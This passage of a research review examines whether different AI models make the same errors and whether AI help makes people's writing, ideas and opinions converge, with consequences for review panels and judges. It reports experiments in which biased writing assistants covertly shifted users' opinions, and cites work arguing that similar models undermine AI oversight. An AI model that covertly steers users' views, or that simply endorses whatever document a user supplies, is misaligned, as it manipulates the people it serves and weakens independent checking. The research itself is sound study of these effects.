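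Shared training also tends to affect judgments about particular cases less directly than a shared AI advisor does. A textbook can teach five doctors how to read a scan, but they still have to read each scan themselves, and each may misapply the lesson differently. A model can give all five an opinion on the scan itself. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) makes a similar point about culture, arguing that photography and film did not summarize, regenerate and rank other works as generative AI does.

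The sentencing studies weaken this view, because they suggest that common sources had left judges with plenty of independence to lose. American federal judges had similar legal training and applied the same statutes, yet they gave the same offender anything from three years to twenty. Some of them belonged to sentencing councils, in which judges consider one another's cases, but Partridge and Eldridge doubted that the councils had produced a common approach. Their doubt could support the expectation that advice on one case leaves a checker's general outlook intact.

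An institution can't easily make both arguments against worrying, that its checkers disagree wildly and that they were hardly independent, unless their errors are very large. If two people's errors have equal variance and the same average bias, the expected squared gap between their answers is 2 × variance × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. For errors of a given size, more disagreement therefore means less correlation.

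### Pushing back against sameness

People may also resist becoming alike. Liu (2026), in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, summarizes a *Nature* report of 1 September 2026 on AI and cultural sameness for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, compares AI with globalization, during which the number of languages has fallen but new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. Liu attributes this resilience to a desire to be distinctive, which grows stronger when people fear that readers will mistake their words for a machine's. More and more writers now avoid phrases that sound like AI.

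*Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) offers some evidence that a shift towards AI style can reverse. On a measure based on how predictable a text is to a language model, writing moved towards AI style in early 2023, by 23% in social discourse and 15% in formal writing. The measure then fell 18% and 12% from those peaks, which left both within about 1% of where they began. The paper attributes the reversal to writers avoiding a style that had become stigmatized. But the themes people wrote about converged even as the style diverged. This is a bad sign for review panels, because an editor needs reviewers to find different faults more than to write in different styles.

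How much independence people lose also seems to depend on how they use a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which heavy users' essays clustered together, while essays by people who only asked for advice or looked things up stayed closer to those written without AI. Checkers who only consult a model might likewise keep more of their own judgment, although light users may have differed from heavy users to begin with.

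Researchers who study cultural change disagree about where this leads. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on generative AI can reduce the variety that cultural progress depends on, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) calls the effect on cultural diversity an open question. Even if Acerbi is right about culture, checkers have less incentive than novelists to be distinctive. Novelists gain readers that way, but a reviewer or a judge gains little and may have to explain any departure from what everyone else concluded.

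### Questions that would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute turns on facts that researchers could establish:

- Do models from different companies fail on the same questions, and do they do so more than people? Questions with known answers allow a direct comparison with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters.
- How far does error correlation rise when checkers share an advisor? An experiment could give the same cases to people with and without one. A narrower spread of answers would not be enough, because answers also bunch together when everyone gets closer to the truth.
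- Does the advisor remove passing scatter or settled opinions? Researchers could have each person judge the same case twice, some weeks apart. If people disagree with themselves nearly as much as with their colleagues, convergence costs a panel little.
- When the advice is wrong, does anybody on the panel notice? This needs planted errors, and a count of how often at least one member objects.
- Does resistance to AI style extend to conclusions? If it does, experienced users should drift apart in what they decide as well as in how they write.
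- Are the final decisions better? The answer may differ between a judge sitting alone and a panel that votes, so each institution would have to test its own aggregation rule.

Other differences concern values. Suppose five years is the right sentence for some crime. In one court, half the offenders get three years and half get seven, depending on the judge. In another, everybody gets seven. The average error is two years in both. People who care most about equal treatment will prefer the second court, while those who care most about avoiding excessive punishment will prefer the first. Researchers can at least measure how much disagreement is of this kind by checking what remains once the judges accept the same facts.

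People also differ on how much everyday accuracy they would give up to avoid a rare mistake that every checker makes at once. An advisor that usually helps may be worth using for routine grant applications but not for approving irreversible steps. The choice depends partly on how often these shared mistakes happen and how much harm they do, both of which can be measured.

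## Whether different AI models err independently

An institution could keep its checkers diverse by having each consult a model from a different company, provided those models failed on different questions. Researchers have compared models on forecasts, estimates, exam questions and open-ended writing, and found a great deal of overlap. Much of it may exist because some questions are hard for every model, and few of the studies gave people the same questions for comparison.

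### Forecasts by models from three companies

Spiro used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each received the question and some background, but not the outcome, and gave a single probability. Spiro calculated the error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from that probability, so a 70% forecast for an event that didn't happen had an error of +0.7.

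| Pair of models | Error correlation, all 568 questions | Error correlation, 414 questions without suspected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Spiro excluded every question that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence, in case they had seen some of the outcomes during training. The correlations, shown in the last column, hardly changed. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The human crowd was far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models.

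Three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent models. Three people whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent people.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome, and that alone makes them correlated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points and no connection to each other or to the events. Their errors would still correlate at 0.86. Spiro took the human range from earlier research, not from people who answered these 568 questions, so we can't tell how much more alike the models' errors were than people's would have been. The figure of 1.2 does show that averaging the three models'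 forecasts would have helped little. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models might behave differently.

### Rough estimates

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of a yes-or-no outcome. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected about 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten.

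Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. At the latter correlation, three different models would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and thirty to only 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by 1.7%, whereas the reduction could have been at least 74% if the errors had been unrelated and unbiased. Groups of five similarly accurate models did 6.6% better than groups of copies of one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

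All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated each time it was asked the same question. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source either, since removing the suspect questions changed the models' average errors by about 5%.

### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests show which mistake a model makes as well as whether it makes one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly.

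| Test results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, which includes many commercial models | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, open models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Some of the agreement is still striking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

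Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

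*similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)*

They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. If this trend has continued, an institution that gives each checker the best model from a different company is choosing models whose errors are especially similar.

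Kim and colleagues simulated the effect such overlap could have on hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. Part of that gap is harmless, since some applicants are unsuitable and twenty careful recruiters would all reject them too.

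### Hard questions or similar models

Two unrelated models can fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 35% of the time on hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Both models would be wrong on 21% of questions, whereas someone who ignored difficulty would multiply their overall error rates of 35% and expect about 12%.

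Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed test results from the same two sources. They used a method from psychological testing to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates predicted. In the HELM results, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted. In the Hugging Face results, some excess agreement remained, and the models grouped more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

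This correction can also hide real similarity. It treats a question as difficult when many models fail it, so a blind spot that all of them share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough account of hidden factors can make any pattern of errors look independent. They conclude that the HELM results are compatible with either little monoculture or a monoculture so complete that it can't be detected in the data.

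Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty to be a minor factor, because similarity was about the same for easy and hard questions. The two papers could both be right, because Goel and colleagues were asking whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were asking how much agreement there is to explain.

The effect of a shared advisor on a panel depends mostly on whether the questions that are hard for models are also hard for people. If they are, the checkers would often have erred together anyway, and the advisor adds little correlation. If a question is hard only for models, the checkers might have answered it well, and differently, without advice. Choosing models from different companies does not help in either case, because all the models find the question hard.

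### Several copies of one model

Checkers who all use the same product get advice from copies of the same model. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested copies of five models on transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player interpreted hints by one of two conventions, and the models had to infer each player's convention from the opening rounds of 250 games. The figures below cover only players who had received at least one hint, because the transcripts contained no evidence about the others.

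| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads a player | 32% | 11% |
| Three copies all misread the player | 16% | 9% |
| Three copies all misread, if errors were unrelated | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers who would all fail as rarely | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies still failed together more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's did. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all misread that player too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. In a follow-up test, giving Opus 5.5 thirteen times as much room to reason did not make it more accurate on these players or make its copies more independent.

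Teams of different Claude models failed together 7.5% of the time, less often than teams of Opus 5.5 copies, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of the joint failures to players who were hard for every model to read. The rest came from difficulties specific to each model, and this part grew as models became more accurate. Mixing models removed this part, but the failures on players that every model found hard to read remained.

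People also fail together more often than chance would explain. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent in data on labelling images, and 2.7 times as often in data on recognizing emotions and on forecasting events. For the Claude models in Hanabi, the figure ranged from 4.7 to 18.6. The tasks differ too much to rank people against the models, but these results are evidence against assuming by default that members of human panels err independently.

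The forecasting data also fit the earlier suggestion that shared training affects judgments about particular cases less than a shared opinion does. After Beaumaster and Schrater allowed for difficulty and skill, forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than members of different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so seeing one another's forecasts may not fully explain the difference.

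### Questions with no single right answer

Checkers often want ideas from a model instead of a verdict, and researchers then have to measure how similar models' responses are without counting errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot. It measured similarity with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Responses to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated responses.

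When prompted for a metaphor about time, most of the models described it as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o generated some of the same phrases as each other in advertisements for a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded that score two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of their similarity.

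Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, without forming a second cluster. A panel whose members all asked about time would therefore still mostly hear about rivers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes models look more uniform than they are on most subjects.

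Neither team collected answers from people. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and, as Kim and colleagues report, found that the models' responses were much more like one another than the people's were. This comparison is better evidence than a similarity score alone that replacing several people's ideas with several models' ideas would reduce variety.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims instead of wording in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics in 200 phrasings, broke the responses into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. GPT-5, the most varied system, scored 2,621, and the top pages of a Google search scored 3,110.

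The search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, and systems that looked up web pages before answering produced more. Variety generally increased over about three years in every family of models except Qwen.

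That increase is compatible with the finding that better models share more errors, because Wright and colleagues measured how much one system's claims vary when people phrase their requests differently, not whether rival systems make the same claims. Their score also counts both true and false claims as variety. The result suggests that checkers who all use one product get somewhat different claims if they ask in their own words, though they would find more variety by reading the search results.

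### Why models fail alike

Spiro offers three possible causes: companies train models on much of the same public text, adjust them to give answers that people prefer, and build them on similar architectures. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. A small comparison by Goel and colleagues helps separate these causes. They compared a Falcon model built on an unusual architecture, called Mamba, with a standard Falcon model and standard models from Meta and Mistral. They did this for versions with and without *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses.

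| Similarity score between two models | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architecture | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developers, same architecture | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Different developers, different architecture | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The tuned versions were more alike than the untuned ones in every comparison, and Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar tuning data. They also conclude that architecture may matter less than training. The untuned models support this, because those from the same developer were more alike than those with the same architecture. The reverse was true of the tuned models, so architecture may still matter. These findings come from a handful of models with seven or eight billion parameters.

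The effect of preference training is harder to isolate, since developers often combine it with instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences produced less varied answers than other models. That finding concerns the variety of one model's answers, so it doesn't show that preference training makes rival models share mistakes.

Overlapping training data is a plausible cause because so much of the similarity is between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 7 percentage points among the open models and 2 points in the HELM results. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish models of the same family from other models by how closely their errors matched. In earlier experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, training on the same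 people's records usually increased shared failures, which is more direct evidence, though for much simpler models. Features of the questions could also lead models to make the same errors.

Outsiders can rarely check whether one model learned from another's output, because companies seldom publish their training data. Kim and colleagues found one suspicious pair, a Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Such a close match suggests a common origin, but researchers can't tell from test answers whether it was shared data, copied output or the same underlying model. To separate these causes properly, someone would have to train large models that differed in only one of these respects.

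### When errors become rare

As AI advisors improve, shared errors do less total damage because there are fewer of them. Suppose three checkers decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each adopts the answer of an AI advisor.

| Error rate of each advisor | Majority wrong if errors are unrelated | Majority wrong if errors are identical | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
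| 30% | 21.6% | 30% | 84 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% | 72 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 1% | 10 |

The rate of extra wrong decisions can never exceed the advisors' error rate, so very accurate advisors cause few of them. But the relative loss grows as advisors become more accurate. Identical errors make the majority wrong 1.4 times as often as independent errors do in the first row, and 34 times as often in the last. That ratio matters most for irreversible steps, where institutions require several approvals to make a disaster almost impossible.

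Errors are still not rare in some areas. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites a finding that leading models of similar accuracy disagree on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions, and at least one model must be wrong each time. An advisor's average accuracy can also overstate its accuracy on the questions a panel considers, because institutions tend to convene panels for harder questions.

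The remaining errors are hard to spot because, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. When three advisors who are each right 90% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are wrong is about one in 700 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if their errors are identical.

Greater accuracy does even less about shared omissions and priorities, which no test of right and wrong answers would detect.

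## Whether AI help makes people's writing, ideas and opinions converge

Different AI models often give similar answers, but a panel of human checkers loses independence only if its members adopt those answers. Researchers have therefore tested whether people's work becomes more alike when they use an AI model. Most of these experiments asked people to write stories or essays, or to brainstorm ideas. Far fewer measured opinions, which are closer to a checker's judgment.

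### Wording

AI rewriting makes prose more uniform. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about a study led by Zhivar Sourati, describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, from Reddit stories to political speeches. The researchers also had three models rewrite thousands of human-written texts, which reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Programs that guess an author's personal characteristics from a text became six percentage points less accurate on average, so the rewriting had removed some of the differences between authors. The meaning seemed mostly unchanged, with the original and rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity in 87% of cases.

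A panel would lose little if AI changed only its members' style, but two texts can be very similar overall and still differ on the point that matters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* had three models use an expert's feedback to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction, while the models' were larger and moved the essays in a common direction. The models also changed the meaning significantly, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar correction reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

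Writing can also become more alike because one group moves towards another. The same paper cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions drew Indian writers towards a Western style. A rise in average similarity is not enough to tell which group changed. If the change is mostly among people whose habits are least common in a model's training text, a panel chosen for its mix of backgrounds could lose more variety than a uniform one.

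### Ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment that later studies often cite. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

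Doshi and Hauser measured similarity of meaning with the same kind of program that Jiang and colleagues used. They scored how similar each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
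| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| That increase as a share of the range among unaided stories | 10.7% | 8.9% |

The stories written with AI help were better individually but more similar to each other. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored high gained little. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get less variety. It is hard to judge how much variety is lost, because the same increase in similarity sounds negligible when expressed as less than one point out of 100 and substantial when expressed as a tenth of the range. Neither figure measures how many distinct stories readers would lose.

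De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 such measurements from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant rise in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a typical piece of work made with AI has a higher similarity score than 63% of unaided work, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

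Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, possibly because people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when a problem is well defined. Checkers usually face well-defined problems, so the average across all tasks may understate the effect on their ideas. The analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in studies comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, although few such studies were available.

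In some experiments, the loss of variety was much larger than the average. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. In one, participants invented a toy using a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, while all the ideas from people working without AI were. Several people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across the experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

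The overlap arose partly because people typed similar requests. Panels are likely to have the same problem, because their members receive the same file, the same question and often the same form. If reviewers' objections overlapped as much as the toys did, a fifth reviewer would add almost nothing to the first four.

People's work also converges more when AI supplies the initial idea. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. They measured how similar the stories in each group were, first by genre alone and then by a score that also reflects plot, themes and style.

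| | Genres per story | Similarity of genre | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.45 | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Student has the idea and outlines it, AI writes | 3.55 | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Student and AI share every stage | 3.76 | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| AI does everything, student approves or rejects | 4.07 | 0.592 | 0.779 |

The AI-led stories individually combined the most genres but were the most alike as a group. A reviewer using a model's checklist might similarly consider more aspects of a paper than before, but the same aspects as every other reviewer. When students helped choose the idea, similarity of genre did not rise but overall similarity did, though some of that may reflect the model's prose style. Every student wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between the first row and the others. Comparing the three AI groups with each other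 is fairer. The students used GPT-3.5, now several generations old.

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays. In three controlled experiments, using AI had the same effect. Readers still rated the later essays as more creative, even when they considered many together, because the varied vocabulary impressed them. An editor who judged whether several reviews were independent by how much their wording differed could make the same mistake.

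Differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict Sourati's finding that AI made style more uniform but left the meaning unchanged. Sourati's team had models rewrite finished texts, which already contained their writers' ideas, whereas an applicant could ask a model what to write about. The studies also measured different properties of the writing, and an essay can use many different words and still be of average complexity. Moon and colleagues found the changes strongest among applicants from minority groups, which fits the possibility that people with less common perspectives lose the most.

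Loss of variety also depends on how an institution provides AI help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's essays, and two assistants with different roles preserved more variety of ideas than a single one did.

### A shifted average and a narrowed spread

Writing with AI can also change what people believe. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

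A team that included Jakesch published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first involved 1,485 people writing about standardized tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words and could accept each one by pressing a key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

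People who saw the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in them cannot explain all of the change.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. Opinions again shifted towards the AI's position, while those of the control group did not. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

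These results concern averages, and a change in a group's average opinion doesn't tell us whether its members became more alike. If four people hold opinions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and an AI assistant argues for 5, their average could rise by half a point in several ways.

| | The four opinions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Everyone moves up half a point | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
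| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 5 | 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Only the two highest move, by one point each | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.50 |

The same shift in average opinion can leave the variance unchanged, cut it by a third or double it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots designed to persuade them. Those with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while some with extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If moderates move towards the AI's view and its strongest opponents don't, the group's opinions can end up further apart than they began.

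A shared shift can still harm a panel when the variance among its answers stays the same. Suppose three checkers answer many questions on this scale, and their errors are unrelated and have a variance of 1.25. A shared assistant then pushes all three half a point too high on half of the questions and half a point too low on the rest. The checkers disagree as much as before, but their error correlation rises from 0 to about 0.17, and their effective number falls from 3 to 2.25. A study that measured only the spread of their answers would not detect this loss.

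In the essays from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people on both sides may instead have moved towards the middle. In the trial already mentioned, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Heavy use was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side, though people with no strong opinion may have let the model do more of the writing. If AI help caused the neutrality, a similar effect on a panel could turn a firm objection into a list of considerations on both sides.

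### Conversations about decisions and policies

Few studies have measured whether conversations with AI bring people's opinions closer together. The broadest is by Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave each of 1,510 people ten tasks from a set of thirty. Some tasks had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on the person's values, such as deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked with an AI model for about three minutes.

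On average, 62% of the considerations the model raised supported the user's initial leaning. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the model's agreement to push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the model to be more agreeable, the gap shrank less. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

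Convergence did not differ significantly between tasks with correct answers and tasks without them. Where there were correct answers, people's answers also became more accurate, so a panel might gain overall. Where there were none, people's choices about fairness or generosity may have become more alike with no gain in accuracy to offset this.

A smaller gap between two groups does not necessarily mean a smaller overall spread, because people within each group also differ. If the groups were equally large and one standard deviation apart, narrowing the gap by 0.22 would reduce the total variance by about 10%, provided the spread within each group stayed the same. A modest increase in that spread would cancel the reduction.

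*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the overall spread of opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, all from different companies. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. Those who discussed policy changed their answers by an average of about one point on a 0-to-10 scale, but their opinions did not converge. The standard deviation rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

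The researchers had chosen proposals that earlier groups of citizens had discussed with one another after reading balanced material and questioning experts. Those discussions made opinions more alike, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13, and brought the parties closer together. Talking to a model did not make opinions more alike, but the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the citizens' discussions had. The six models' effects were also very similar, with no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving each member of a panel a model from a different company might therefore do little to stop a shared shift.

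The two experiments may have produced different results because opinions converge less when they are already settled. Many people have a view on taxes or energy, but few have thought about how many hours to spend training each of two imaginary horses, one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes towards four highly polarized issues. A checker who opens a new case file usually has a general outlook but no opinion about the case, and so may be more like the participants in the horse task.

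Some studies of "polarization" provide little evidence on whether opinions converge. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for instance, covers three kinds of polarization: dislike of the other side, beliefs about how far apart the two sides are, and people's own positions. Only the third is comparable to a checker's judgment, and people can come to dislike their opponents less without changing their own positions.

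Political opinions online may even have moved apart. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The shift was enough to move the median user on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments became less hostile over the same period.

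Wang and colleagues could not observe AI use directly, so they estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They measured political position by comparing commenters' phrases with those in congressional speeches. A model that supplied more of each party's standard phrases could therefore make comments look more partisan without changing anyone's opinion. Still, the shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of AI help.

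The researchers attribute the shift to models' tendency to agree, since comments that seemed to be AI-assisted moved towards the position of the post they were answering. On Reddit, people mostly reinforced posts from their own side, which drove the sides apart. Members of a panel all respond to the same submission, so if their models tended to endorse whatever document the user supplies, every member could be pushed towards approving it.

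### From stories to verdicts

Experiments on stories and brainstorming are most relevant when checkers have to come up with possible flaws, alternative explanations or questions for a witness. In that work, less variety directly hurts the panel if the lost ideas were worth having. Most of these experiments used ratings to measure the quality of ideas, so they can't show whether the missing ideas would have exposed a serious problem.

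We can learn much less about verdicts from experiments on creative writing. A story has no correct version, so similarity between stories doesn't measure whether people's errors are correlated. Participants also have little reason to resist a suggestion, whereas a checker can test it against evidence and may have to defend the decision.

Experiments in which people and an AI system judge the same evidence are a closer match. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether arrays of twelve faces were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed.

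Switching at that rate could make a large panel less accurate. Suppose eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and a shared advisor is right 80% of the time. If everyone who disagrees with the advisor has a 33% chance of switching, each person's accuracy rises to 73%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 92% to 87%, because when the advisor is wrong, it misleads many people at once. People might switch less often on subjects they know well, or more often if the AI gives reasons, so the rate for professional checkers could be quite different.

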